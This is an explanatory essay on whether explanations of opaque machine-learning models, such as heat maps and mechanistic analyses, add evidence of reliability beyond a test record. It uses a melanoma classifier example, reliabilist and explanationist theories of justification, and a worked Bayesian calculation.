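# Explanation as evidence that a machine-learning model is reliable

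## Reliability, explanation and the dispute over opaque models

The epistemology of machine learning studies when people are justified in believing what a trained computer model outputs. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with settings, often many millions, that a computer has adjusted to fit a collection of examples. Biologists use such models to predict the shapes of proteins and doctors use them to read medical images, though often nobody can follow how the model gets from input to output. Some philosophers think a model's proven reliability is enough to justify believing its output, while others think a person must be able to explain how the output arose. Still others take positions in between, on which explanation matters because of what it shows about reliability.

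Suppose a hospital has a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) that labels photographs of moles as "melanoma" or "benign". Its developers tested it on 1,000 photographs that they had not used to build it and whose true diagnoses they knew, and it labelled 950 of them (95%) correctly. A dermatologist now photographs a new patient's mole, and the classifier labels it "melanoma". The dispute is about what justifies her in believing that label.

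### The classifier and its test

The classifier's track record is its observed rate of correct outputs on cases whose true answers are known, here 950 in 1,000. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain what can be inferred statistically from such a record. Suppose that photographs and diagnoses come in pairs (X, Y), drawn at random from a probability distribution P. The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(X) = Y for such a pair. The success rate on the test photographs is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, provided the developers never looked at those photographs while choosing f. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, then implies that, before the N test cases are drawn, the chance that the observed rate will differ from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 photographs and a δ of five percentage points, the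 bound is about 1.3%.

All of this holds for cases drawn from P, and the new patient may not be one of them. Her hospital may use a different camera or see younger patients. The guarantee no longer holds under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it is used on. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated so that many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value.

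A test can also overstate a model's reliability when its data share a flaw with the training data. Suppose the clinic that supplied most of the melanoma photographs printed a label along the edge of each one, and the classifier learned to respond to the label. The label is a shortcut, or spurious feature: it predicts the answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. If the test photographs came from the same clinics, the classifier still scores 95%, but it may miss most melanomas in a hospital that prints no labels. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes machine learning practice as rife with models that excel in training but fail in use, because of this kind of shift in the data or because of confounding information.

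The dermatologist cannot settle the matter by inspecting the classifier because it is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow or survey the steps by which it reaches its output. The usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys, and the philosopher Juan Durán starts from it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Opacity in this sense comes from human limits as much as from the machine. Humphreys draws a comparison with a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can check line by line, but nobody can check the classifier's computation for a single photograph that way.

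Researchers have two main ways of addressing this. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained model's output afterwards, for instance with a map colouring the pixels that most influenced the word "melanoma". *Justifiability and AI* describes such methods as approximations to the opaque model, and notes the criticism that they merely rationalise its decisions after the fact. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal variables and steps by which the model computes its output, and researchers test it by intervening on them. For example, they might find a variable that rises whenever a printed label is present, set it to zero, and check whether the output changes from "melanoma" to "benign".

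### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism offers one answer to the dermatologist's question. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation tend to produce error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs.

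In his exact statement, Goldman separates processes by their inputs. A belief from a process that takes no other beliefs as inputs, such as seeing, is justified if the process is reliable. A belief from a process that works on other beliefs, such as inference, is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is at least conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. No other beliefs are justified. Reliability need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable or to be able to defend the belief.

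Goldman adds a condition about neglected evidence. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that those memories are fabrications. Jones continues to believe what he remembers. Goldman denies that this belief is justified, because Jones could have weighed his parents' testimony and would have stopped believing his memories if he had. A dermatologist who relies on the classifier's output after a trustworthy technician has told her that the camera is faulty is in the same position, even if the technician is wrong.

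Goldman confines belief-forming processes, "with some hesitation", to events inside the believer's nervous system, so the relevant process is the dermatologist's inference, not the classifier's computation. He also suggests that such a process should accept inputs of any content. Without this requirement, inferring whatever the Pope asserts would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, and Goldman thinks that beliefs formed in that way would still be unjustified. Believing whatever the classifier outputs looks similar, so on the 1979 theory her justification probably has to come from something more general, such as inductive reasoning from the 950 successes.

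How reliable a process is also depends on how broadly it is described. Goldman raised this problem himself, and Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, calls it the generality problem and counts it among the theory's most important difficulties. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test photographs showed melanomas, and that the classifier caught 80 of them and raised false alarms on 30 of the 900 benign moles. It was right 950 times overall, but only 80 of its 110 "melanoma" outputs were correct, about 73%. Relying on the classifier is therefore a 95% reliable process, while relying on it when it outputs "melanoma" is a 73% reliable one. The dermatologist is doing both, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing between such descriptions.

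### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) places the reliable process in the algorithm rather than in the believer's mind. His computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purposes at hand. To achieve this, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using diverse reliability indicators, which are methods, practices and bodies of knowledge that lend an algorithm credibility and need not reveal its inner workings. One indicator is validation, in which developers might compare the algorithm's prediction of a disease's course with earlier patients' records. Others are the expert knowledge people use to choose data and settings, and open scientific debate. In one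 such debate, after the system BenevolentAI helped researchers propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other clinicians warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the proposers accepted limits on where the system's output held. The resulting justification is provisional. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it in terms of defeasible reasons, which further information can overturn.

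Durán prefers to think of reliability as a propensity, "not merely a matter of track record". He follows William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument is one that would usually give favourable results across an appropriate range of cases if those cases arose. Durán contrasts this with Goldman's "frequentist" reliabilism, although Goldman left open whether "tendency" means long-run frequency or propensity, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague on the point.

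The choice between treating reliability as a past frequency and treating it as a propensity matters a great deal for the value of explanation, though Durán thinks that little in his chapter depends on it. Two mole classifiers could each succeed on 950 of the same 1,000 photographs, one by responding to the mole and the other by responding to the printed label. They would have the same past frequency of success but very different propensities to succeed with patients in other hospitals. If reliability is a propensity, a track record is evidence of reliability but does not constitute it, and other evidence may bear on it too.

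Durán's main illustration is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They reported an area under the curve of 0.954, which is the probability that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. Durán describes this figure as being right about 95% of the time, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because nothing in it draws on any theory of crime or evidence about the causes of crime.

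Most readers will share the verdict, but it is hard to derive from the definition. If reliability is a propensity towards true outputs, the missing theory is only evidence against it, and the network could still be reliable. If the missing theory is enough by itself to make the network unreliable, then indicators are part of what reliability is, and computational reliabilism requires more than a tendency towards true outputs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which applies the view to astronomy, adopts the simpler reading, on which reliability depends only on an algorithm's propensity to produce trustworthy outputs. That reading seems better because it keeps the view reliabilist and treats the indicators as evidence.

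Whether an explanation could be an indicator of reliability is unclear. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine and say that the view does not require transparency. They later add transparency to the list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. These statements seem hard to reconcile, and Durán and Jongsma leave the relation between transparency and their view for later discussion.

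### Strict explanationism

Strict explanationism holds that a person must be able to explain how a model reaches its outputs before being justified in believing them. Durán, who opposes the view, formulates a version in which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. Inkeri Koskinen has made a related claim about science as a whole, which Peters (2024) quotes and rejects in *Living with Uncertainty*. The claim is that with opaque applications "there can be no rationally grounded relationships of trust", because the applications are not fit objects of trust and no human can take proper responsibility for how they work.

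The demand is most persuasive when someone asks the dermatologist why she believes what she does. A colleague who had examined the mole would mention its border and colour, but she can answer only that a machine which is usually right has output a word. This is a reason to expect most of the machine's outputs to be true, but it contains nothing about this mole beyond the output itself. If a justified belief about a patient requires reasons that concern the patient's condition, a higher success rate, even 99.9%, will not supply them. Durán and Jongsma themselves concede that opacity seems to conflict with the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

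The name can be confusing because "explanationism" is also a general theory in epistemology, which holds that beliefs are justified by inference to the best explanation of one's evidence. Someone who holds the general theory can reason that the best explanation of 950 correct diagnoses is that the classifier detects melanoma, and can therefore believe its next output without knowing how it detects melanoma. A strict explanationist about models would say that this person is not yet justified.

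### What each side holds against the other

Reliabilists think the demand for explanation is far too strong, because it would rule out beliefs that nobody proposes to give up. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert and a novice both believe, correctly, that the bird on a branch is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the novice is guessing, but the expert still cannot spell out the mental steps behind the identification, just as an engineer cannot spell out the steps by which a network classifies birds. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors rely on MRI scanners whose workings they do not fully understand.

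Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation could deliver what its advocates want. Making an opaque algorithm A transparent requires a second procedure P that displays A's workings, perhaps as a heat map. But P may itself be opaque, and it may ignore relevant variables or group things misleadingly, so a user who trusts P has only moved the problem from A to P. This is a serious argument against treating explanation as the foundation of all justification. It is a weaker argument against treating explanation as useful evidence, because a reliabilist can ask whether P usually gets things right, just as with A.

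Strict explanationists object that a person can be reliable without knowing it. The standard example is a clairvoyant whose visions are reliably true but who has no reason to think so. Rabinowitz reports the common intuition that such beliefs are unjustified. This example is a problem for Goldman's basic clauses, but less so for the dermatologist, who has seen the test results. *The epistemic cost of opacity* makes a related objection that applies even to a doctor with evidence that the system is reliable. It argues that the doctor is merely lucky when the output is true, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. Even so, the doctor's belief could still be justified, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge.

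Computational reliabilism also raises a worry about deference. If the classifier is right more often than the dermatologist, the view seems to imply that she should abandon her own judgement whenever they disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) draws out this consequence and concludes that the view cannot yet settle such disagreements. Durán and Jongsma reply that a reliable output justifies a belief but does not by itself justify acting on it. Smart and colleagues agree that moral justification needs something more. The dispute discussed below is about belief.

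Humphreys, himself a reliabilist, raised a difficulty for the view. A success rate counts every error equally, but one egregious mistake, such as placing an innocent person at a crime scene, may be enough reason to stop calling a system reliable, even though the rate hardly changes. Durán responds by tracing systematic errors of this kind to an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator. For example, a face-recognition system that never encountered surgical masks has been shown to be reliable only for uncovered faces. This response is sensible, but Durán thereby concedes that people need to know the conditions under which a good record will continue, which the record alone does not show.

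Both sides overlook the possibility that an explanation is evidence of reliability. A heat map that lit up the printed label and left the mole dark would give the dermatologist a strong reason to doubt that the classifier tends to be right about her patients. That tendency is what a reliabilist cares about, so she could accept this reason without holding that justified belief requires explanation. Can an explanation then change how far she is justified in believing the next output, by giving her evidence of reliability that the classifier's track record does not already contain?

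## The claim that explanation is evidence of reliability

People who hold a middle position think that a model's outputs are worth believing because the model is reliable, and that an explanation is one way to find out whether it is. Let R be the hypothesis that the classifier tends to be right about patients like the dermatologist's, and let T be everything she already knows that bears on R, including the track record. An explanation E gives her new evidence if R is more or less probable given T and E than given T alone. She can do without E if T already supports R strongly enough.

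It follows that having an explanation is not enough, because its content matters. Suppose researchers show her, correctly and in full detail, that the classifier output "melanoma" because of a label printed at the edge of the photograph. She can now explain how the output arose, but she should stop believing it. Durán's formulation of strict explanationism would still count her as justified in believing it, because it makes knowledge of the path to the output sufficient as well as necessary. A strict explanationist could reply that the path must run through relevant features. But a relevant feature seems to be one that will keep predicting melanoma in new patients, and a classifier that uses such features is to that extent reliable. Requiring a good explanation therefore already seems to involve requiring reliability.

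### Three forms of the thesis

Middle positions differ over what an explanation can do for someone who already has the model's track record. The three forms described below, and their names, are this report's own classification.

On the indicator form of the claim, an explanation is one sign of reliability among several, and other signs can outweigh or replace it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* presents a recent version of computational reliabilism that is compatible with this view. It groups reliability indicators into technical performance, fit with the scientific standards of the field, and social practices such as auditing. Scientific fit includes whether the features a system uses are relevant to its task. For a model that takes in a few chosen measurements, the list of inputs may be enough to judge their relevance. An image classifier finds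 its own features in the pixels, so checking their relevance requires some kind of explanation.

The same paper treats the past success of human-AI teams in beating both the human and the AI system alone as an indicator of reliability that is "evidential rather than constitutive". Such successes strengthen the case that a team is reliable, but a team can be reliable without them, since no team can beat an AI system that is already perfect. Explanation could also be evidence of reliability without being part of what makes a model reliable, because a classifier that nobody can explain may still be reliable.

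In the extension form of the claim, an explanation lets people rely on a model's record in conditions where nobody has tested the model. The 950 successes are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work at a hospital with a different camera. If researchers found that the classifier responds to the irregular border of a mole, and the new camera captures borders equally well, the dermatologist there would have a reason to expect similar success. Testing another 10,000 photographs from the original clinics would not give her that reason.

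The further-condition form of the claim holds that a belief must meet some condition besides reliability, and that an explanation helps people check whether it does. The condition might be safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, or competence, meaning a stable disposition to get things right in suitable circumstances.

### Believing the output and believing in the classifier

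The dermatologist needs to justify both the belief that this patient's mole is a melanoma and the belief that the classifier is reliable. Computational reliabilism, as Durán defines it, justifies the first belief by the classifier's reliability. Test results and explanations are ways to justify the second.

A visiting doctor who has never seen the test results might believe the classifier's output anyway. If the classifier is in fact reliable, Durán's definition implies that this doctor is justified in believing that the mole is a melanoma, even though nothing justifies him in believing that the classifier is reliable.

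Goldman defends a separation of this kind in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism*. In his example, Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence that he has since forgotten. A psychologist falsely persuades him that his memory has become poor. Goldman is willing to say that Ichabod is no longer justified in believing that his old belief is justified, but he denies that this alone makes the old belief unjustified. In 1979 he was stricter about Jones, who ignored his parents' testimony about his memories.

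Goldman adds that one might concede that a lack of higher-level justification always counts against the lower-level belief, even if other factors can outweigh it. If so, evidence about the classifier is always relevant to the belief about the mole. An explanation that supported the classifier's reliability would remove a reason against believing its output, and one that revealed a shortcut would add a reason against believing it.

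### Mishra's defence of transparency

*Transparent AI: reliabilist and proud* (Mishra, 2021) defends transparency while accepting reliabilism. Mishra welcomes Durán and Jongsma's use of reliabilism in medicine but argues that they underestimate what people can learn from some transparency methods, because they conflate different kinds of opacity.

Durán and Jongsma argued that transparency methods cannot fully overcome a model's opacity. Mishra asks what they mean by opacity. Writing about machine learning traditionally uses the word for a mismatch between the model, which optimises a mathematical function in very many dimensions, and people, who reason on a small scale and look for meanings they recognise. If that is what they mean, Mishra finds it unclear why transparency methods should be insufficient to overcome it.

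The distinction matters because each kind of opacity implies a different standard for a successful explanation. A heat map will always fail by Humphreys's demanding definition. Opacity as a mismatch comes in degrees, and a heat map can reduce it by translating part of the computation into something a dermatologist recognises, such as the edge of the photograph. A reliabilist can go further and say that an explanation only has to turn out differently, often enough, for reliable classifiers than for unreliable ones, even if it doesn't overcome opacity at all. A heat map that showed only whether the classifier was responding to the mole or to the label would still be valuable evidence, even though it left out almost everything about the computation.

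In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer their commentators together and do not name Mishra. They insist that computational reliabilism is an alternative to transparency, since it does not require inspecting the algorithm's inner workings and avoids the regress they had raised against transparency methods. But they also say that their list of reliability indicators is open to additions and that the indicators have no fixed ranking. Their example of a possible addition, suggested by another commentator, Grote, is methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about each output. They say that such estimates cannot establish trust by themselves but can contribute to it alongside other indicators.

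That concession gives a reliabilist who favors transparency most of what she needs. An uncertainty estimate also comes from a further procedure that could go wrong, and Durán and Jongsma do not reject it on that account, so the regress is no reason to reject heat maps either. Heat maps are, however, harder to check. If uncertainty estimates are good, about 90% of the outputs marked as 90% certain should be correct, and developers can count how many are. Nobody has a record of the classifier's true reasons to compare with a heat map. This is a good reason to give heat maps less weight until researchers have tested them, but it does not justify leaving them off the list.

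### Reasons a user can give

The visiting doctor who doesn't know the test results is a problem for anyone who wants computational reliabilism to help people decide what to believe. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that a reliabilism meant to guide action must require internal justification, meaning reasons that the person can provide. External justification requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anybody knows it is. Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Nico Formanek, in an early statement of computational reliabilism, already ask people to give reasons why a process is reliable, and conclude that the view combines internal and external justification.

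A committed externalist could answer that a definition of justification need not include instructions for applying it. A mushroom is poisonous or harmless whether or not the forager knows which. But she still has to decide what to eat, and advice to eat only harmless mushrooms doesn't help her much. Schmidt and Blatt read computational reliabilism as a theory meant to help doctors and regulators decide which systems to trust, and their argument is convincing for a theory of that kind.

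They also argue that the relevant process includes the user. Suppose a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The reliability of the process can therefore depend on who reads the output.

Schmidt and Blatt's main example comes from KIARA, a project developing a robot to help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot draws a map of radiation, but the map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta rays. A police officer who does not know this might assume that an unmarked part of a contaminated laboratory is safe. Schmidt and Blatt offer this as an illustration and do not measure how officers read the map. The example adds to the thesis that explanation is evidence of reliability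 by showing that information about how the map works can also make the officer's own beliefs more reliable, because she learns when to disregard the map. Similarly, a dermatologist who knew about the printed label could ignore the classifier whenever a label was visible, and a larger share of her remaining beliefs would be true.

Most users cannot investigate a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and under expert scrutiny. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and the steps they have taken against them. Because certifiers need this information to get an idea of where errors might come from, Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism "cannot bypass all issues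 of transparency".

This conclusion is weaker than it may appear. A construction model describes how people built the classifier, not how the trained classifier gets from a photograph to "melanoma". It would reveal the label shortcut only if the developers had already noticed it. Schmidt and Blatt have shown that a usable reliabilism needs some information about the inside of a system, but post-hoc and mechanistic explanations are worth adding only if they reveal things the developers did not know.

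How much evidence a user needs may also depend on the stakes. Schmidt and Blatt use a standard example in which someone remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to wait until then to deposit a cheque. People are inclined to say that he knows the bank will be open if a late deposit means a small fine, but more inclined to say that he ought to check if it means disaster. Schmidt and Blatt infer that when errors are morally serious, a process must be right more often to count as reliable, and the user's reasons must be more elaborate. Some philosophers reject this inference and hold that stakes affect only what it is sensible to do. On their view, the dermatologist can be justified in believing the output and still be wrong to operate without further tests.

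### Evidence inside a reliabilist theory

Some epistemologists hold that reliability and evidence both matter to justification. Their theories draw on evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. These theories are about belief in general, but they show how an explanation could matter to a reliabilist.

Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism*, states one such theory. A person's belief that p is justified if and only if:

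1. she has some evidence E;
2. she bases her belief that p on E;
3. believing that p on the basis of E is a reliable type of process; and
4. she has no more inclusive body of evidence E′ such that believing that p on the basis of E′ is not a reliable type.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Comesaña introduced the evidence requirement partly to handle the case of the reliable clairvoyant, who counts as unjustified because he has no evidence for his visions.

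An explanation can affect whether a belief meets the fourth condition. Suppose the dermatologist bases her belief on the output and the track record, but has also seen a heat map that highlights the printed label. Her evidence then includes the heat map, and believing "melanoma" on all of that evidence may not be reliable. If it isn't, her belief fails the test. If she next learns that the output stays the same when someone crops the label out of the photograph, her total evidence may support the belief again, provided she bases the belief on all of it. In Comesaña's own example, a person believes that Fred is older than nine because Fred has grey hair, but also knows that Fred has a condition that can cause early greying and that Fred goes to college.

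The condition covers only evidence that the dermatologist has, so she does not violate it if she never asks for an explanation. The theory therefore makes explanation relevant but not required. It also allows her to avoid bad news by not looking for it, which seems a weakness in any theory meant for people who can choose what to investigate.

Comesaña thinks that describing processes by their evidence also solves the generality problem. The dermatologist's evidence includes the word "melanoma", so on this proposal the relevant figure is the 73% for "melanoma" outputs rather than the overall 95%. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, replies that the problem returns as a question about how to describe the evidence. The dermatologist's evidence could be described as a "melanoma" output, a "melanoma" output for a photograph without a printed label, or a "melanoma" output on a Tuesday.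 Explanations may help here, although Beddor does not discuss them. If researchers found that the classifier responds to labels, they would have a reason to count labelled and unlabelled photographs separately, but no similar reason to count Tuesdays separately.

Goldman's synthesis requires that a belief fit the person's evidence and that a reliable process produced it. He imagines Shirley and Madeleine, who have the same evidence for a hypothesis and both give it a probability of 0.45, which is exactly what the evidence supports. Madeleine worked the figure out with well-practised skill, while Shirley guessed, so only Madeleine's opinion meets the second requirement. Two doctors could likewise look at the same record and heat map and become equally confident in the classifier, one because she understands what heat maps can show and the other because the colours impressed him.

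Beddor finds it unsatisfying to add evidence as a separate requirement, because doing so doesn't explain why evidence should matter to a reliabilist. He proposes to define evidence in terms of reliability. Roughly, a mental state such as a visual experience gives someone a reason to believe p if a reliable process available to her would lead from that state to the belief that p. Further reasons come from processes that are reliable when the beliefs they start from are true. One reason can also undercut another by indicating that the other is not a good guide to the truth.

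Beddor combines this with the philosopher John Pollock's procedure for deciding which reasons survive. Every reason counts as "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in if and only if no reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason survives if it is in at every level from some point on. Suppose the dermatologist has the track record as a reason to believe the output, a heat map that undercuts that reason by highlighting the label, and a report that the heat-map program was broken. At level 1, the heat map defeats the record and the report defeats the heat map, so only the report is in. At level 2, the record is back in because the heat map was out at level 1, and it stays in at every later level. The dermatologist is again justified in believing the output because she has learned that the explanation was unreliable.

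A case that Beddor adapts from Comesaña shows that an explanation may be evidence for one person and not for another. A trainee doctor sees a pattern of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but has not studied the material and does not know the connection. The symptoms make the disease very probable, yet they do not seem to support the trainee's believing that the patient has it. A heat map or circuit diagram could likewise be a near-perfect sign that a model is unreliable, but a dermatologist who could not interpret it would have no evidence of this until someone told her what it meant.

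### Is this just reliabilism?

Critics can object that the middle position collapses into the view it was supposed to improve on. If an explanation matters only because of what it reveals about reliability, the middle position looks like reliabilism with some advice attached about collecting evidence. Set out in full, the objection has three premises:

1. On the middle position, an explanation bears on justification only as evidence that the model is reliable.
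2. If an explanation bears on justification only in that way, the model's reliability is all that justifies believing an output.
3. Any view on which the model's reliability is all that justifies believing an output is reliabilism.

The claim that explanation matters only as evidence of reliability fits the indicator and extension forms fairly well. It does not fit the further-condition form, unless safety and competence turn out to be the same as reliability. Competence might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that competences either are too general to settle whether a particular belief is justified or "collapse" into reliable processes. Safety is harder to reduce to reliability, since a safe belief has to be true and a reliably formed one can be false. The radiation map is a different kind of exception, because there an explanation makes the user more reliable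 as well as being evidence about the system, though a reliabilist can accept that.

The second premise is the weakest because it moves from what an explanation is evidence of to what provides justification, and these can differ. Suppose two doctors use the same reliable classifier. One has seen only its track record. The other has also seen a heat map that highlights the printed label, and does not know that the heat-map program was broken. The classifier is equally reliable for both, but the second doctor has an apparently good reason to distrust it, and she seems unjustified if she ignores that reason. Evidence about reliability therefore affects justification in its own right, even when it is misleading. A strict reading of Durán's definition implies that both doctors are equally justified, which conflicts with Goldman's 1979 verdict on Jones.

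Whether the resulting view counts as reliabilism depends on how broadly one uses the word. It is not computational reliabilism as Durán defines it, because on that definition the algorithm's reliability is sufficient. It is reliabilism in Beddor's broader sense, on which justification is largely a matter of reliable formation, because he explains evidence itself in terms of reliability. Comesaña, however, argues that the probability used to measure how well evidence supports a belief must measure rational support, which does not reduce to frequencies or other non-epistemic facts. He concludes that the right combination of evidentialism and reliabilism is not a version of either.

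The objection is partly right about classification. The indicator and extension forms are versions of reliabilism in the broad sense, and Mishra's subtitle suggests that some of their defenders will accept that description. But explanations can still be important if they matter only as evidence of reliability, just as blood tests are important although they matter only as evidence of disease. To show otherwise, a critic would also need to show that the track record already contains whatever an explanation could reveal about reliability. That is a question about probabilities, and classifying the views as reliabilist does not answer it.

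### Whether understanding becomes dispensable

Strict explanationists make the opposite complaint, that the middle position gives explanation too small a role. If an explanation matters only as evidence, anything that provides equally good evidence can replace it. A certifier could test the mole classifier in every kind of hospital where doctors use it and issue a certificate, and the dermatologist could then believe its outputs without anyone understanding how it works. Anyone who thinks a doctor should believe things about a patient for reasons that concern the patient will find the certificate no better than the bare success rate.

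Defenders of the middle position have to accept that understanding is dispensable in this sense. Goldman accepts something similar about explanation in general. He argues against the theory that beliefs are justified when they belong to the best explanation of a person's experiences. In his view, explanatory quality is a sign of justification only because good explanations tend to be true. Someone who values understanding for its own sake will think this gets the order of importance wrong.

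This drawback seems acceptable when the question is what to believe. One dermatologist might have trial results from every kind of hospital, while another can explain how the classifier works but has no results from outside the original clinics. It is hard to see why only the second could be justified in believing the classifier's next output. On the middle position, understanding may still be useful for other purposes, such as designing a better classifier or answering a patient's questions.

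Evidence that could replace an explanation is not always available. For example, no certifier could run a large trial on a rare type of melanoma with a dozen recorded cases. An explanation of how the classifier treats such moles might then be among the best evidence available.

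## How much an explanation adds to a track record

One can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, to check whether an explanation would add any information about reliability to a track record. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. A version with odds is easier to use for comparing two hypotheses. The new odds of H₁ against H₂ are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

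### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the dermatologist knows that the mole classifier either responds to real signs of melanoma, in which case it is sound, or relies on the printed label. Based on her experience with similar classifiers, she gives the first possibility a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. On photographs from the original clinics, either kind of classifier would be right 95% of the time. The score of 950 out of 1,000 is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

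Her own hospital prints no labels. It photographs only moles that another doctor has found suspicious, and about half of them are melanomas. A sound classifier would be right there 93% of the time. One that relied on the label but had also learned a little about moles would be right 65% of the time. She should expect an accuracy of 0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 65%, or 84.6%.

Researchers now apply an explanation method that tests for shortcuts. It flags 70% of the classifiers that rely on a shortcut and 20% of those that do not. If it does not flag this classifier, the probability that the classifier relies on a shortcut is (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.14, and the expected accuracy rises to about 89%. If it does flag the classifier, that probability is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.6, and the expected accuracy falls to about 76%.

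A clean result has a probability of 65% and a flag 35%, and the average of the two expected accuracies, weighted by those probabilities, is again 84.6%. The explanation doesn't improve the classifier, but it is useful because the dermatologist can act differently depending on the result. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own. Without the explanation, she would do best to always follow the classifier, and would expect to be right 84.6% of the time. With it, she could follow the classifier after a clean result and her own judgement after a flag, and expect to be right about 86% of the time. If she were right only 70% of the time on her own, she would follow the classifier in either case, and the explanation would affect only how confident she should be.

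The effect also depends on how suspicious she was at first. If she had given the shortcut a probability of 0.02, she would have expected an accuracy of 92.4%, and a flag would have lowered that only to about 91%.

### Testing the classifier directly

The dermatologist could instead run the classifier on ten of her own patients, wait for the biopsies and count the correct answers. If nine are correct, the likelihood ratio is (0.93⁹ × 0.07) / (0.65⁹ × 0.35), or about 5 to 1 in favour of a sound classifier. The ratio for a clean explanation is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, slightly less than the ratio for three correct local answers in a row. The ratio in favour of a shortcut is 3.5 to 1 for a flag and 5 to 1 for a single local mistake.

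| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shortcut | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test score only | 1 to 1 | 30% | 84.6% |
| Clean explanation | 2.7 to 1 for sound | 14% | 89.1% |
| Flag | 3.5 to 1 for shortcut | 60% | 76.2% |
| 9 of 10 local cases correct | 5 to 1 for sound | 8% | 90.8% |
| 9 of 10 correct, then a flag | 1.4 to 1 for sound | 23% | 86.6% |
| 186 of 200 local cases correct | over 10¹⁹ to 1 for sound | almost 0 | 93.0% |

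Ten local cases are better evidence than the explanation, but a flag would still raise the probability of a shortcut from 8% to 23% after those cases. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the flag and the test results are independent for a given kind of classifier.) After 186 correct answers in 200, a flag would make no practical difference.

She should not take the ratio of 10¹⁹ literally, because the calculation allows for only two kinds of classifier. A third kind might rely on some other shortcut that happens to work at her hospital too. Her conclusion about accuracy would still hold, because 186 correct answers in 200 support an accuracy of about 93% there, whatever the classifier is responding to.

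### When a record makes an explanation redundant

Philosophers call this kind of redundancy screening off. Evidence D screens off E from a hypothesis H if P(H | D and E) = P(H | D), so that someone who already has D learns nothing more about H from E. Roche and Sober apply this idea to explanation in general in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*. Suppose researchers know how often people with lung cancer have been heavy smokers. When they learn that Joe has lung cancer, they should become more confident that he smoked heavily. They then learn that if Joe smoked heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober hold that this should not make them any more confident, because the frequencies already determine how confident they should be.

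Roche and Sober's thesis is about the fact that a hypothesis *would explain* an observation. A heat map instead gives information about what a classifier responds to, and their argument does not imply that this information is worthless. Evidence that is screened off by better evidence can also still be useful to someone who lacks the better evidence. As Roche and Sober note in *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), the morning's air pressure screens off the barometer reading from the afternoon's storm, yet the reading is still evidence of a storm. A dermatologist with no local test results is in a similar position to someone who has only the barometer reading.

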